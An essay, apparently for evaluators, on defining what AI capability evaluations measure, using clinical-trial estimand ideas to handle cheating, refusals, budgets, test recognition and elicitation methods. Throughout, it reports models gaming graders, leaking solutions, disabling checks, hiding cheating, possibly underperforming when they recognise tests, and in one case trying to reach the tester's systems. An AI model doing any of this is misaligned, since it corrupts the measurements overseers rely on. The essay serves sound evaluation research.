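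Suppose that, with nothing to exploit, the model would have succeeded on one attempt in six at each of the two tasks where it cheated. Its success rate over all four tasks would have been 8 out of 24, or 33%. Discarding overstates the success rate here because the model cheated on the tasks it found hardest. Nobody knows whether Sol did the same, but it would be unsurprising for a model to look for a shortcut when it is stuck.

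Discarding also differs from ICH's principal stratum strategy, although both narrow the question to part of the population. A principal stratum would consist of tasks on which the model would not cheat under the chosen method, whereas discarding removes individual attempts in which it cheated. If a model cheats in two of six attempts, the task stays in the data with the other four. If it cheats in all six, the whole task drops out, and the set of remaining tasks could differ if the evaluation were run again.

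Comparing two models makes this worse, because dropping the tasks on which each model cheated leaves the two scored on different tasks. The comparison of infected patients in the vaccine example has the same flaw. An evaluator could define a genuine stratum, such as the tasks on which neither model would cheat, and use repeated runs to estimate which tasks belong to it. But if that stratum contained few long tasks, the result would be of limited use for a threshold, because long tasks matter most to a claim about automating research.

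The loss of long tasks is also why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide. Several of the tasks that would show where Sol's success rate falls off have no data, so a wide range of curves fit the remaining results about equally well.

### The score if the exploit had not been available

Most readers probably want to know how Sol would have done with nothing to exploit, which calls for a hypothetical strategy. In the four-task example, the answer was 33%, between the 25% obtained by counting cheating as failure and the 75% obtained by counting it as success. The true rate always lies between those two, provided the evaluator catches all the cheating and closing the exploit would not change the other attempts. For Sol, the corresponding range is about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, which is too wide to be much use.

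A trial statistician would have to predict such a score from other data, but an evaluator can repair the task and run the model again. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, describes several repairs in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Evaluators can delete files that leak the solution, stop the model from editing the files used in scoring, harden a server against unintended attacks or restrict internet access.

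After the repair, the evaluator should repeat every attempt at the task, including those in which the model did not cheat. Suppose a model solves half its attempts at a task and gets stuck in the other half, and that it cheats whenever it gets stuck. Its honest success rate is 50%. In six attempts, it solves three and cheats in three. If the evaluator keeps the three honest successes and repeats only the other three attempts, the model gets a second chance only where it failed. It will solve 1.5 of the repeats on average, for a total of 4.5 out of 6, or 75%. Repeating all six attempts would give 50% on average, as would restoring the model to the moment before it cheated, with the exploit closed, and letting it continue.

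Repairing the task without changing the rest of it can be difficult. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, but it allows models to install software packages and visit approved sites in its cyber evaluations, where models had also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. If an evaluator cuts off all access, the score reflects how the model performs without an answer key and with poorer tools, which is a different hypothetical scenario from the one intended. If the model finds a new exploit in the repaired task, the evaluator has to start again.

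Removing a faulty task is easier than repairing it, but it changes the population of tasks. When METR prepared its current suite, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, in some cases because the task was easy to exploit, and it added 73 new ones. METR acknowledges that the new mix slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, but considers the better suite worth that change.

### Which cheating should count

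"Cheating" covers events that may call for different strategies. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, distinguish *solution contamination*, in which a model obtains information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the scoring system without doing the task as intended. They searched CAISI's old records for both, and the rates they report are lower limits. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models found answers or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of runs, which CAISI traced to two models, GPT-5 and o3. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, 0.1% of runs succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code and 0.2% by disabling the checks. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which a model must attack a server through a specified vulnerability, 4.8% of runs succeeded by crashing the server with a flood of requests or a similar generic attack.

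According to ICH, a hypothetical scenario interests regulators mainly when there is a clear reason to expect the intercurrent event to play out differently in practice than in the trial. Sol's hidden test suite existed only because METR was testing the model, and real hacking targets don't come with a published walkthrough. In both cases it makes sense to ask how the model would have done without exploiting these. But a real attacker who wants a server offline can crash it by any means. If the claim is about the ability to disrupt servers, the 4.8% should count as successes. If it is about exploiting particular vulnerabilities, they should count as failures, or the evaluator should block the generic attack and rerun the evaluation.

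ICH lets investigators define an intercurrent event as narrowly as they need, for instance as stopping a drug because of toxicity, and choose a strategy for each event they define, as long as they record the details accurately. An evaluator could do the same for each kind of cheating. CAISI has partly done this by rewriting its CVE-Bench prompt. The old prompt forbade models to look up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as human researchers do. The new prompt allows them to download the code but forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made exploits. Downloading the code is now part of the method, so it no longer needs a strategy.

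CAISI's advice on handling cheating runs is less satisfactory. CAISI suggests that evaluators may discard these runs when they are rare and, when they are common, build a check into the scoring that marks them as failures. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, solves 300 without cheating and "solves" another 48 by cheating, which is the CVE-Bench rate. Its score is 30.0% if cheating counts as failure, 31.5% if those runs are discarded and 34.8% if cheating counts as success. These differences are modest, and they would almost vanish at the Cybench rate of 0.3%. But an evaluator does not know a new model's rate in advance, and two models on either side of the line between "rare" and "common" would get scores that mean different things. Always marking cheating as failure would avoid this with no extra work.

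### What stating the estimand would have settled

METR already had a standard way of treating cheating, so it did not choose among the three figures after seeing them. A stated estimand would mainly have helped its readers, who would have known that 11.3 hours measures what Sol does within the rules while exploits are available, and that the other two figures, 270 and 71, measure different things. Someone who saw only "between 11 and 270 hours" might have mistaken the range for one very imprecise measurement.

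ICH also asks investigators to report how many intercurrent events occurred in each group, and when. METR describes Sol's cheating rate as the highest it has detected but gives no number. A cheating rate for each task could help readers see how much of the gap between the figures comes from a few long tasks.

However, no definition would have made the 11.3 hours robust. The composite score depends on detecting cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it in some of its hacking tests. AISI used another language model to search the records, and warns that the rates it found are lower limits. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their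 written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for the results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has gone undetected in those results.

A definition could not supply more long tasks either. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for strong models, but evaluators will still have to decide what to do when a model cheats.

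### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters that block such requests. A refusal earns no marks, so treatment policy and a composite strategy give the same score, which measures what the model does with its safeguards in place. That is a reasonable estimand for how much harm ordinary users could do with the product, but a poor one for the capability of the underlying model, which may become accessible if a user gets around the safeguards or someone steals the model and removes them.

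Suppose again that there are 50 hacking tasks and the threshold is 25 solved, or 50%. A model refuses 20 tasks and solves 18 of the other 30. Counting refusals as failures gives 18 out of 50, or 36%, which is below the threshold. Discarding them gives 18 out of 30, or 60%, which is above the threshold but covers only the tasks the model was willing to attempt, and these may be the tamer ones. If a version of the model that does not refuse solves 9 of the remaining 20, the total is 27 out of 50, or 54%, which is the answer to the hypothetical question.

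Some evaluators already work this way. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol alongside the final one, and AISI tests models with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies) asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and describe any attempt to get around the safeguards.

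"If the model did not refuse" needs to be specified as carefully as ICH's "if the patient does not take additional medication". It could mean that the developer switches off a filter, that a user finds a prompt that gets past it, or that someone retrains the model to comply. Retraining might also make the model slightly better or worse at the tasks. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the original and retrained models on similar but harmless tasks, which neither should refuse.

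### Exhausted budgets

Whether running out of tokens is an intercurrent event depends on how the evaluator defines the method. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI on how long a hacking task models can complete "given a 2.5M token limit". That limit is part of the estimand, so reaching it is not an intercurrent event. A run that uses 2.5 million tokens without finishing the task has followed the method in full and failed.

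Suppose instead that the claim concerns what the model can do with 10 million tokens, but the evaluator could only run 2.5 million. The result at 10 million tokens is then missing data, like the eventual outcome of the cancer patient whose trial ended first. The evaluator can often collect it by saving the state of the run and resuming it later. An evaluator who instead counts the run as a failure assumes that the extra tokens would not have helped, which is risky because scores often rise with the budget. METR checks after its runs whether the model had a sufficient token budget.

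For a task with partial credit, an evaluator can also use the score at the time the event occurs, which ICH calls a "while on treatment" strategy. If a model has completed six of an attack's ten stages when the tokens run out, it scores 60% under this strategy and zero if only a finished attack counts. ICH recommends reporting the timing of the event alongside such an estimate. If the model progressed steadily and completed the six stages over 2.5 million tokens, that would suggest that a longer run might finish the attack. If it completed them in the first 200,000 tokens and then made no progress, that would suggest that it was stuck.

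### Recognition of the test

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested. The network's guidance treats this as a threat to *external validity*, the extent to which results hold outside the test, because real use is unlikely to contain the same cues. Recognition partway through a run fits ICH's definition of an intercurrent event, since it affects how to interpret the score. Recognition from the first prompt may be more naturally called a flaw in the test conditions. In either case, the model could deliberately underperform, and its score would then understate its capability.

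Unlike a refusal, a model's recognition that it is being tested is often invisible. Evaluators can look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, and the network asks them to report any they find, but the absence of such remarks does not show that the model took the task for real use. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, in tests by Apollo Research, another evaluator, Sol's outputs far less often mentioned being tested than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautioned that Sol might have recognised tests less often or recognised them without saying so. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

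An evaluator who uses all the scores as they stand is applying the treatment policy strategy, which is fine if recognising the test makes no difference to performance. Under the hypothetical strategy, the evaluator estimates how the model would perform if it believed the task was real. Dropping the runs in which the model mentioned a test would not give this estimate, for the same reason that dropping the cheating runs does not, and because runs in which it recognised the test without saying so would remain. A better approach is to make the test harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI does something like this for misbehaviour by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model respond instead. This is harder for dangerous capabilities, because few real conversations contain a complete cyberattack.

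### Crashed environments

If the server running a test fails, the attempt's score is missing data, and the natural remedy is to rerun the attempt. METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks. Leaving out the crashed runs would be safe only if crashes were unrelated to the outcome. Long runs have more time to crash, so leaving out crashed runs could remove the hardest tasks.

The evaluator needs to check what caused the crash. A server crash caused by a fault at the cloud provider gives missing data, but one caused by the model attacking the server, as on CVE-Bench, does not. A fault can also lead the model to cheat. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it, and the model under test persistently tried to cheat, even running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Counting that run as an honest failure or an ordinary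 case of cheating would be misleading, because the task had no legitimate solution.

| Event | Strategy | Question answered | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Composite variable (failure) | What does the model solve within the rules while an exploit is available? | Reliable detection of cheating |
| Cheating | Treatment policy | What will the grader accept, by any means? | The grader's original scores |
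| Cheating | Hypothetical | What would the model solve with no exploit? | Fresh attempts at repaired tasks |
| Refusal | Composite variable or treatment policy | What does the model do with its safeguards on? | Scores with safeguards on |
| Refusal | Hypothetical | What would it do if it did not refuse? | A version that does not refuse, with a check that its skills are otherwise the same |
| Exhausted budget | Composite variable (failure) | What does the model finish within the limit? | Whether each run finished |
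| Exhausted budget | While on treatment | How far does it get before the limit? | Partial scores and their timing |
| Exhausted budget | Hypothetical | What would it do with a larger budget? | Longer or resumed runs |
| Recognition of the test | Treatment policy | How does the model do on this test, whether or not it recognises it? | Scores from all runs |
| Recognition of the test | Hypothetical | How would it do if it took the task for real use? | Tasks that it cannot tell from real use |
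| Crashed environment | None, as this is missing data | The same question as for the other runs | Reruns of the affected attempts |

### When counting an event as failure is not cautious

Whether marking doubtful attempts as failures is strict depends on the claim. If a company advertises a model as a capable engineer, giving no credit for cheating protects the customer. But if the company claims that its model is *not* capable of something dangerous, each attempt marked as a failure makes the claim easier to support.

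Drug regulators know this problem from *non-inferiority trials*, which aim to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Suppose the existing drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and the new one by only 6, with a margin of 3. The new drug should fail. Now suppose that half the patients in each group stop treatment and get no benefit. If the analysts include everyone, the average reductions are 5 and 3, and the difference of 2 is within the margin. In a trial meant to show that one drug is *better*, the same shrinkage would make the company's claim harder to support.

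ICH warns about this effect when investigators use the treatment policy strategy in non-inferiority trials, and says they can choose an estimand that prioritizes detecting differences. In those trials, the problem is that the two groups' results become more similar. In capability evaluations, the composite strategy usually causes the problem, by lowering a single score. As in the trials, an evaluator has to know which way an error would push the conclusion before calling the error conservative.

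Suppose a model solves 22 of the 50 hacking tasks within the rules and cheats on six more. If cheating counts as failure, it scores 22, below the threshold of 25. A developer who wants to show that the model is below the threshold should first count all six as successes. If the total were still under 25, the model would be below the threshold, at least for these tasks and this method. Here the total is 28, and the model would reach the threshold if it could solve three of the six without cheating. This is a tipping-point analysis like those used for missing outcomes in trials, and it identifies the tasks to repair and rerun.

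The 11.3 hours was the lowest of METR's three estimates for Sol, so it was the least cautious basis for saying that the model could not automate AI research. METR instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol could not do this and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That was sensible given the data, but the evidence for the safety conclusion therefore came largely from outside METR's own test.

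## The case for measuring performance under a fixed set of methods

The fixed-set estimand is the easiest of the three to estimate well, because the evaluator writes down every method before the first run. With one method on the list, the score is an average over repeated runs, and its error shrinks predictably with more runs. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 50 tasks. One run per task gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and ten runs per task give about 4. With ten methods on the list, the evaluator can correct for the highest score being the best of ten. An evaluator searching for the best possible method can't make a similar correction, because more runs of the methods already tried provide no information about the untried ones.

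Other people can also check the result. If two competent teams run the same listed method and get very different scores, at least one of the tests went wrong, and they can look for the error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly recommends that evaluators compare their early results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

A list written in advance also limits what an evaluator can do after seeing the scores. Without one, a developer who hopes for a low score could stop after one poor prompt, and a critic who hopes for a high one could keep trying prompts until one succeeds by luck. The network considers *preregistration* best practice, meaning that evaluators write, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they set up the model for testing.

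### Comparing models and dates

The US government's guidance on running such tests is still a draft as far as its published versions show. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft, known as NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The international network builds on it and was still linking to that version in July. (CAISI, which produced the draft, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)

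Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing a test as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. On comparability, the network, guided by the draft, says that evaluators should always score models with the same criteria and graders, but that how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. If they want to know what a model is capable of, a poorly suited prompt "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately".

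Princeton's researchers also quote this line from the draft of NIST AI 800-2: "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The draft therefore supports fixing the method to compare models, but it gives no general reason to do so when the aim is to find out whether a model is dangerous.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) explains the case for a standard harness by comparing it to a wind tunnel. Engineers test two airfoils in the same airflow and on the same mounting so that they can attribute a difference in the measurements to the airfoils. The measurements don't guarantee how either airfoil will perform in other conditions. Similarly, a standard harness lets evaluators measure the model's contribution, but only for that harness. The paper recommends separate evaluations for a model in a reference harness and for a complete, optimised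 agent.

A shared setup can make models easier to compare, as METR's time horizons show. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes is well inside that interval. The two models can still be compared more precisely than the interval suggests, because METR's errors are highly correlated across models, with much of the uncertainty coming from which tasks are in the suite. When METR removed seven problematic tasks, both horizons rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

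Keeping a setup the same can be hard. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an interface that had no option for generating several responses at once, so the harness used more tokens for each action. The old token limit would therefore have allowed fewer actions. METR responded by allowing 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then, though the gains beyond 5 million were modest. How similar two test scenarios have to be for a valid comparison is an open research question, according to *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026).

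### What the evaluator has to write down

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of systems that produce things such as software and designs, divides an evaluation protocol into the task set, the metrics, the run configuration and the analysis plan. In E9(R1)'s terms, the first three help define the estimand, and the analysis plan mostly describes the estimator. The survey puts "failure accounting" in the analysis plan, but rules for handling refusals and similar events belong in the estimand.

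To fix a method, an evaluator needs to record at least the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact text the model receives, including any formatting the harness adds |
| Tools and harness | The version of the code, the tools available and any internet access |
| Sampling settings | The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and the reasoning effort |
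| Token budget | The limit for each attempt, and any time limit |
| Attempts per task | The number allowed and the rule for choosing among them |
| Scoring | The version of the grader, and the treatment of cheating, refusals and exhausted budgets |
| Model version | The exact version, and whether its safeguards are on |
| Serving provider | The company running the model, the numerical precision and the maximum context length |

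The serving provider is easy to overlook. Companies that host the same model may reduce the amount of text it can take in or store its parameters at lower precision, and the network warns that these changes can materially alter the model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* names bugs and instabilities at providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for newer models. Developers usually have to make threshold decisions about these newer models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises recording the serving software, precision, caching and batching for both models when comparing two.

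Even with a complete list, a model can produce different text each time it is run. The network notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, partly because of how the provider groups requests together. The list fixes the probability that the model solves each task (s in the earlier definition), but the evaluator still needs repeated runs to estimate it.

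An estimand statement for a hacking evaluation might read:

> The estimand is the probability that Model X submits a task's secret code in at least one of ten independent attempts, averaged over the 50 tasks in version 1.2 of the suite. Each attempt uses the 3 March version of the model, on the developer's own servers with safeguards off. The model works in version 2.0 of the harness with the prompt in Appendix A, a command line and no internet access. It runs at temperature 1 and the highest reasoning effort, for up to 2.5 million tokens. An attempt counts as a failure if the model breaks the task's rules, refuses or runs out of tokens. The evaluator reruns any attempt that an infrastructure fault interrupts.

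This set has only one method. A developer who wanted three methods could list three prompts and define the estimand as the highest of the three averages. Repeating the whole ten-attempt procedure five times would estimate the same estimand more precisely, but allowing fifty attempts instead of ten would change the estimand. A developer who uses this statement to show that the model is below a threshold would still need a tipping-point analysis of the rule-breaking attempts.

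### Attackers can use methods that are not on the list

Someone who steals a model or gets around its safeguards can use any prompt or harness, including ones the evaluator considered and left out of the fixed set. A standard method may also suit some models better than others, so a low score could be due to a poor fit rather than a weak model.

The choice of harness made a large difference in METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness and less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's harness. METR could not run exactly the same tasks in both, but expected the results to be reasonably comparable. An evaluator whose fixed set of methods included only the Codex harness would have reported less than half the horizon that METR did.

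That result also counts against one version of the objection. The developer's harness did worse than the outsider's, so an evaluator can't assume that a model will do best in the harness its developer built. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different work.

Still, the choice of standard harness can determine which model ranks first. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks in harness X and 40% in harness Y, while model B solves 50% in X and 55% in Y. Evaluators who all use X will agree that A is better, even though B does better in Y. The choice of prompt can also change the ranking, because developers train models to expect particular formats. *Inference for Reasoning Models* suggests calling a test with identical prompts a "controlled common-prompt comparison" and one with each model's own format an "operational checkpoint comparison". Neither comparison is enough to show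 that a difference comes from the models' architecture.

An evaluator could reduce this problem by fixing a *rule* for adapting the method, much as a trial's treatment can include a background drug "dosed as required". For example, an engineer might spend 20 hours tuning the prompt for each model on a separate set of tasks. This is fairer to models with unusual formats, but it makes the test harder to repeat because another engineer would write a different prompt. It also doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by spending 200 hours.

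### Whether a lower limit is enough for a threshold decision

A defender of the fixed-set estimand can accept that attackers have other methods and still maintain that the result is accurate. If a model solves 15 of 50 tasks with a given prompt, it can solve at least 15 of them, whatever methods anybody invents later. On this view, the harm comes only from people who read the 15 as a ceiling, and the remedy is clearer reporting. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the NIST draft similarly advises organisations to make qualified claims and avoid generalising benchmark results beyond their intended scope.

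The reply works when the score is above the threshold, since a better method can only raise it, or when the aim is to follow progress over time. It fails when the score is below the threshold and the decision depends only on the score. The developer in the hacking example may describe 15 as a lower limit. But if it releases the model without safeguards because 15 is below the threshold of 25, it has treated 15 as an upper limit, even though a harness that solves 28 already exists.

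Preregistration prevents a developer from choosing a method after seeing the scores, but the developer can still choose a weak one beforehand. A developer who lists only the bare prompt, and then runs it exactly as planned, has followed the rules.

One possible remedy is a safety margin. If a good harness raised earlier models' scores from 15 to 28, a factor of nearly 1.9, the developer could require safeguards at 13 tasks with the bare prompt instead of 25. The test would remain inexpensive to run and repeatable. But the factor comes from other models, and a new model might gain more. If it gained by a factor of 2.5, a model that solved 12 tasks with the bare prompt would solve 30 with the harness, and the developer would have released it without safeguards. Epoch AI reports that harnesses matter most for weaker models, so a margin based on older models could instead be too strict for stronger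 ones. The developer can find out how much the new model gains only by testing other methods on it.

METR has a better argument for relying on its scores. It treats them as rough *upper* limits on what models can do in practice, because models have rarely performed as well in real settings as on its tasks. For example, agents that could complete many hour-long coding tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. If models lose more performance in real settings than they would gain from replacing METR's harness with the best one, a fixed-set score could be a cautious basis for a decision. However, the score measures neither the loss nor the gain, and both could change with the next model. The argument is also weaker for hacking tasks that closely resemble real attacks, because the smaller drop in performance compensates less for a poor method.

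METR also did not rely on the score alone when it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its likely successors posed low risk. It extrapolated the trend in OpenAI's models to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, tried other harnesses, and checked whether more tokens would help. It also obtained assurances from OpenAI that it did not independently verify, including one that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools that it knew would drastically improve performance. This assurance concerns the best methods known at the time, so METR's conclusion depended partly on the dated estimand.

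## The case for measuring performance under the best methods known on a date

The basic argument for the dated estimand is that a developer deciding today whether to release a model needs to know what people can get it to do today. In the hacking example, the evaluator might report that the model solved 28 of the 50 tasks with the best method known on 1 March.

This estimand prevents an evaluator from listing only a weak method, which a fixed-set estimand allows. It also keeps the work manageable, because an evaluator using a date of 1 March has to consider only the techniques known by then, not those people will invent by December. And it suits decisions that a developer can revise. If somebody publishes a better harness in June, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards then.

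Several regulators, developers and evaluators already call for something like this, though their wording often covers more than one quantity.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that companies can show they meet these obligations by signing and following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers dangerous capabilities.

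Appendix 3.2 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk of missing capabilities the model has and of being deceived by a model that deliberately underperforms. The suggested techniques include adjusting the computing budget and the harness, writing better prompts and fine-tuning. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment. They must also match the harnesses and tools with which they expect people to use it. The glossary adds that elicitation should help to measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained".

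Read as an estimand, these phrases describe at least three different quantities, and perhaps four. The scores here are invented:

| Wording in the Code | Methods covered | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| "state-of-the-art techniques" | The most advanced methods on the date of the test | 28 |
| Match "misuse actors" | Methods that a particular kind of attacker could use on that date | 22 |
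| Match the "expected use context" | The harnesses and tools of the planned products | 17 |
| What "can likely be attained" | Possibly also methods that people will probably find later | 32 |

State-of-the-art performance and performance in the hands of a particular attacker are both dated estimands, but the latter covers a smaller set of methods. The expected use context is closer to a fixed set of methods, since the developer knows which products it plans to sell. The glossary's phrase could be close to the any-method estimand, depending on how one reads "likely". It does not specify who would attain the capability or by when. A lawyer could argue that a 40% chance of somebody getting the model to solve 32 tasks within a year is not "likely", but a safety team would want to know about it.

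As Appendix 3.2 is structured, matching attackers and products is only a minimum, so a developer can't stop at 22 or 17 if state-of-the-art techniques would reach 28. But the appendix doesn't settle whether a developer who expects 32 within the year should act on 28 or 32.

The requirement changes over time because Samwald and colleagues name no approved methods. They define "best practice" as what developers accept as best "at any given point in time", and "state of the art" as going beyond that. Without the second definition, companies that all tested lazily could set a low standard for one another. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the same text, the chairs ask for regular updates, for example every two years. A list of approved harnesses would probably be out of date well before the first update.

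Samwald and colleagues also allow developers to use less advanced methods if these can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A low score with a weak prompt can't do that, but less advanced methods might suffice if the developer made the tasks much easier, for example by giving the model nine-tenths of an attack and asking for the rest. If the model still failed, a better harness would be less likely to make it succeed.

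Testers who are required to use state-of-the-art methods can still put in different amounts of effort. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and say that testers need enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. A team with 200 days would probably find better prompts than a team with 20, even if both knew the same techniques. An estimand that depends on the best known method therefore has to include a limit on the effort spent adapting that method to the model.

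### How OpenAI, AISI and the international network describe the target

OpenAI comes closest to stating a dated estimand for a particular attacker. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says evaluations should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract from the model. Evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds" (another word for harnesses). They also tailor their testing to the access an attacker would have, and may fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

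The most advanced harness and the attacker's best harness may differ, so this wording is ambiguous in the same way as the Code's. OpenAI resolves the ambiguity by aiming for the "high end" of what it expects attackers to achieve. It regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because harnesses keep improving, and says it will reassess its evaluations as needed.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that evaluations give a lower bound when their purpose is to get an upper one. OpenAI addresses this by adding a margin. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU and California, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible precaution, but a dated score cannot show how large the margin should be, because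 that depends on how much methods will improve.

The wording may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI did not introduce one in any of the announcements on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing dangerous capabilities at "the upper limit" of a model's abilities, but in practice its procedure finds the best result that AISI's staff can get with the techniques they know, so the estimate is tied to a date. The researchers work through a checklist that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. They also report techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.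 AISI acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and that current methods often transfer poorly from one model to another.

By contrast, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the UK belongs, says that elicitation "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound". It advises evaluators to bring out capabilities to the level relevant to what they want to measure. The two positions are compatible because the network's guidance covers many kinds of test. Someone choosing a model for customer service wants to know how it will perform with ordinary prompts, so results from an elaborate harness would be misleading. For a dangerous capability, the relevant level is what an attacker could reach. An evaluator who follows the network's advice still has to specify that attacker, because "a relevant level" could otherwise justify almost any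 amount of effort.

### What "known" means

Suppose the developer built the harness that lets the model solve 28 tasks but has never published it, and the model solves 23 with the best published harness. The model is then over the threshold of 25 only if methods known only to the developer count as known.

If only published methods count, the answer is 23. Outsiders can check this figure by searching the same papers and code repositories. But the developer has direct evidence that the model can do more, and it would be odd to ignore that in a safety decision. The developer's unpublished methods may also spread, because employees leave and other engineers may independently build something similar.

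Counting every method known to the developer gives 28, but it gives companies a reason to do little research on elicitation, since knowing fewer methods makes their models look safer. Outsiders also have to trust the company to disclose what it knows, as METR did when it relied on OpenAI's assurance about its own internal techniques.

Counting only the methods an attacker could use matches the harm most closely. An attacker can have fewer methods than the developer, since a stranger with an ordinary account cannot fine-tune a model whose weights are secret. But an attacker can also have methods the developer has never heard of, such as a prompt shared privately among criminals. The developer can only guess at these, although investigations of past misuse might help.

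Evaluators therefore need to describe the attacker carefully. AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their expertise in the subject and their computing resources. A subject expert can write a better request and is better able to tell whether the answer is right. Elsewhere in the Code, Samwald and colleagues define one type of hostile group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. With a similarly concrete description of the attacker, an evaluator would know whether, for example, to include a method that costs €200,000 to run.

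One model may need several such descriptions. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help for novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while its "Critical" threshold partly concerns help for experts. A method that only experts can use is relevant to the "Critical" threshold but perhaps not to the "High" one. It could quickly become relevant to both if somebody turned it into a program that a novice could run.

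It seems best to count a prompt as known if any competent engineer would write it in an afternoon, even if nobody has written it yet. People usually know a technique, such as asking the model to plan before it acts, rather than a specific prompt, and each new model needs its own version. The estimand should cover known techniques together with a stated amount of work to adapt them, such as 200 hours.

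A reasonable default would be to count all methods published or known to the developer, then remove those that the specified attacker could not afford or lacks the access to use. A developer that removes a method because it is secret should have to explain why it expects the secret to last. In the example, the unpublished harness is counted and the answer is 28, unless the developer can justify expecting the harness to stay secret.

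### Why the best of ten scores is too high

Looking for the best method usually means trying many, which increases the bias from reporting the highest score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten methods on 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 40% under every one of them. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 51% on average. The evaluator would report that the model exceeds the 50% threshold, although its true success rate is below it under every method.

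A single method with a true rate of 40% has about a 10% chance of solving 25 or more tasks by luck. With ten such methods, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%.

The size of the bias follows approximately from a short formula:

average best score ≈ p + c × √( p(1 − p) / n )

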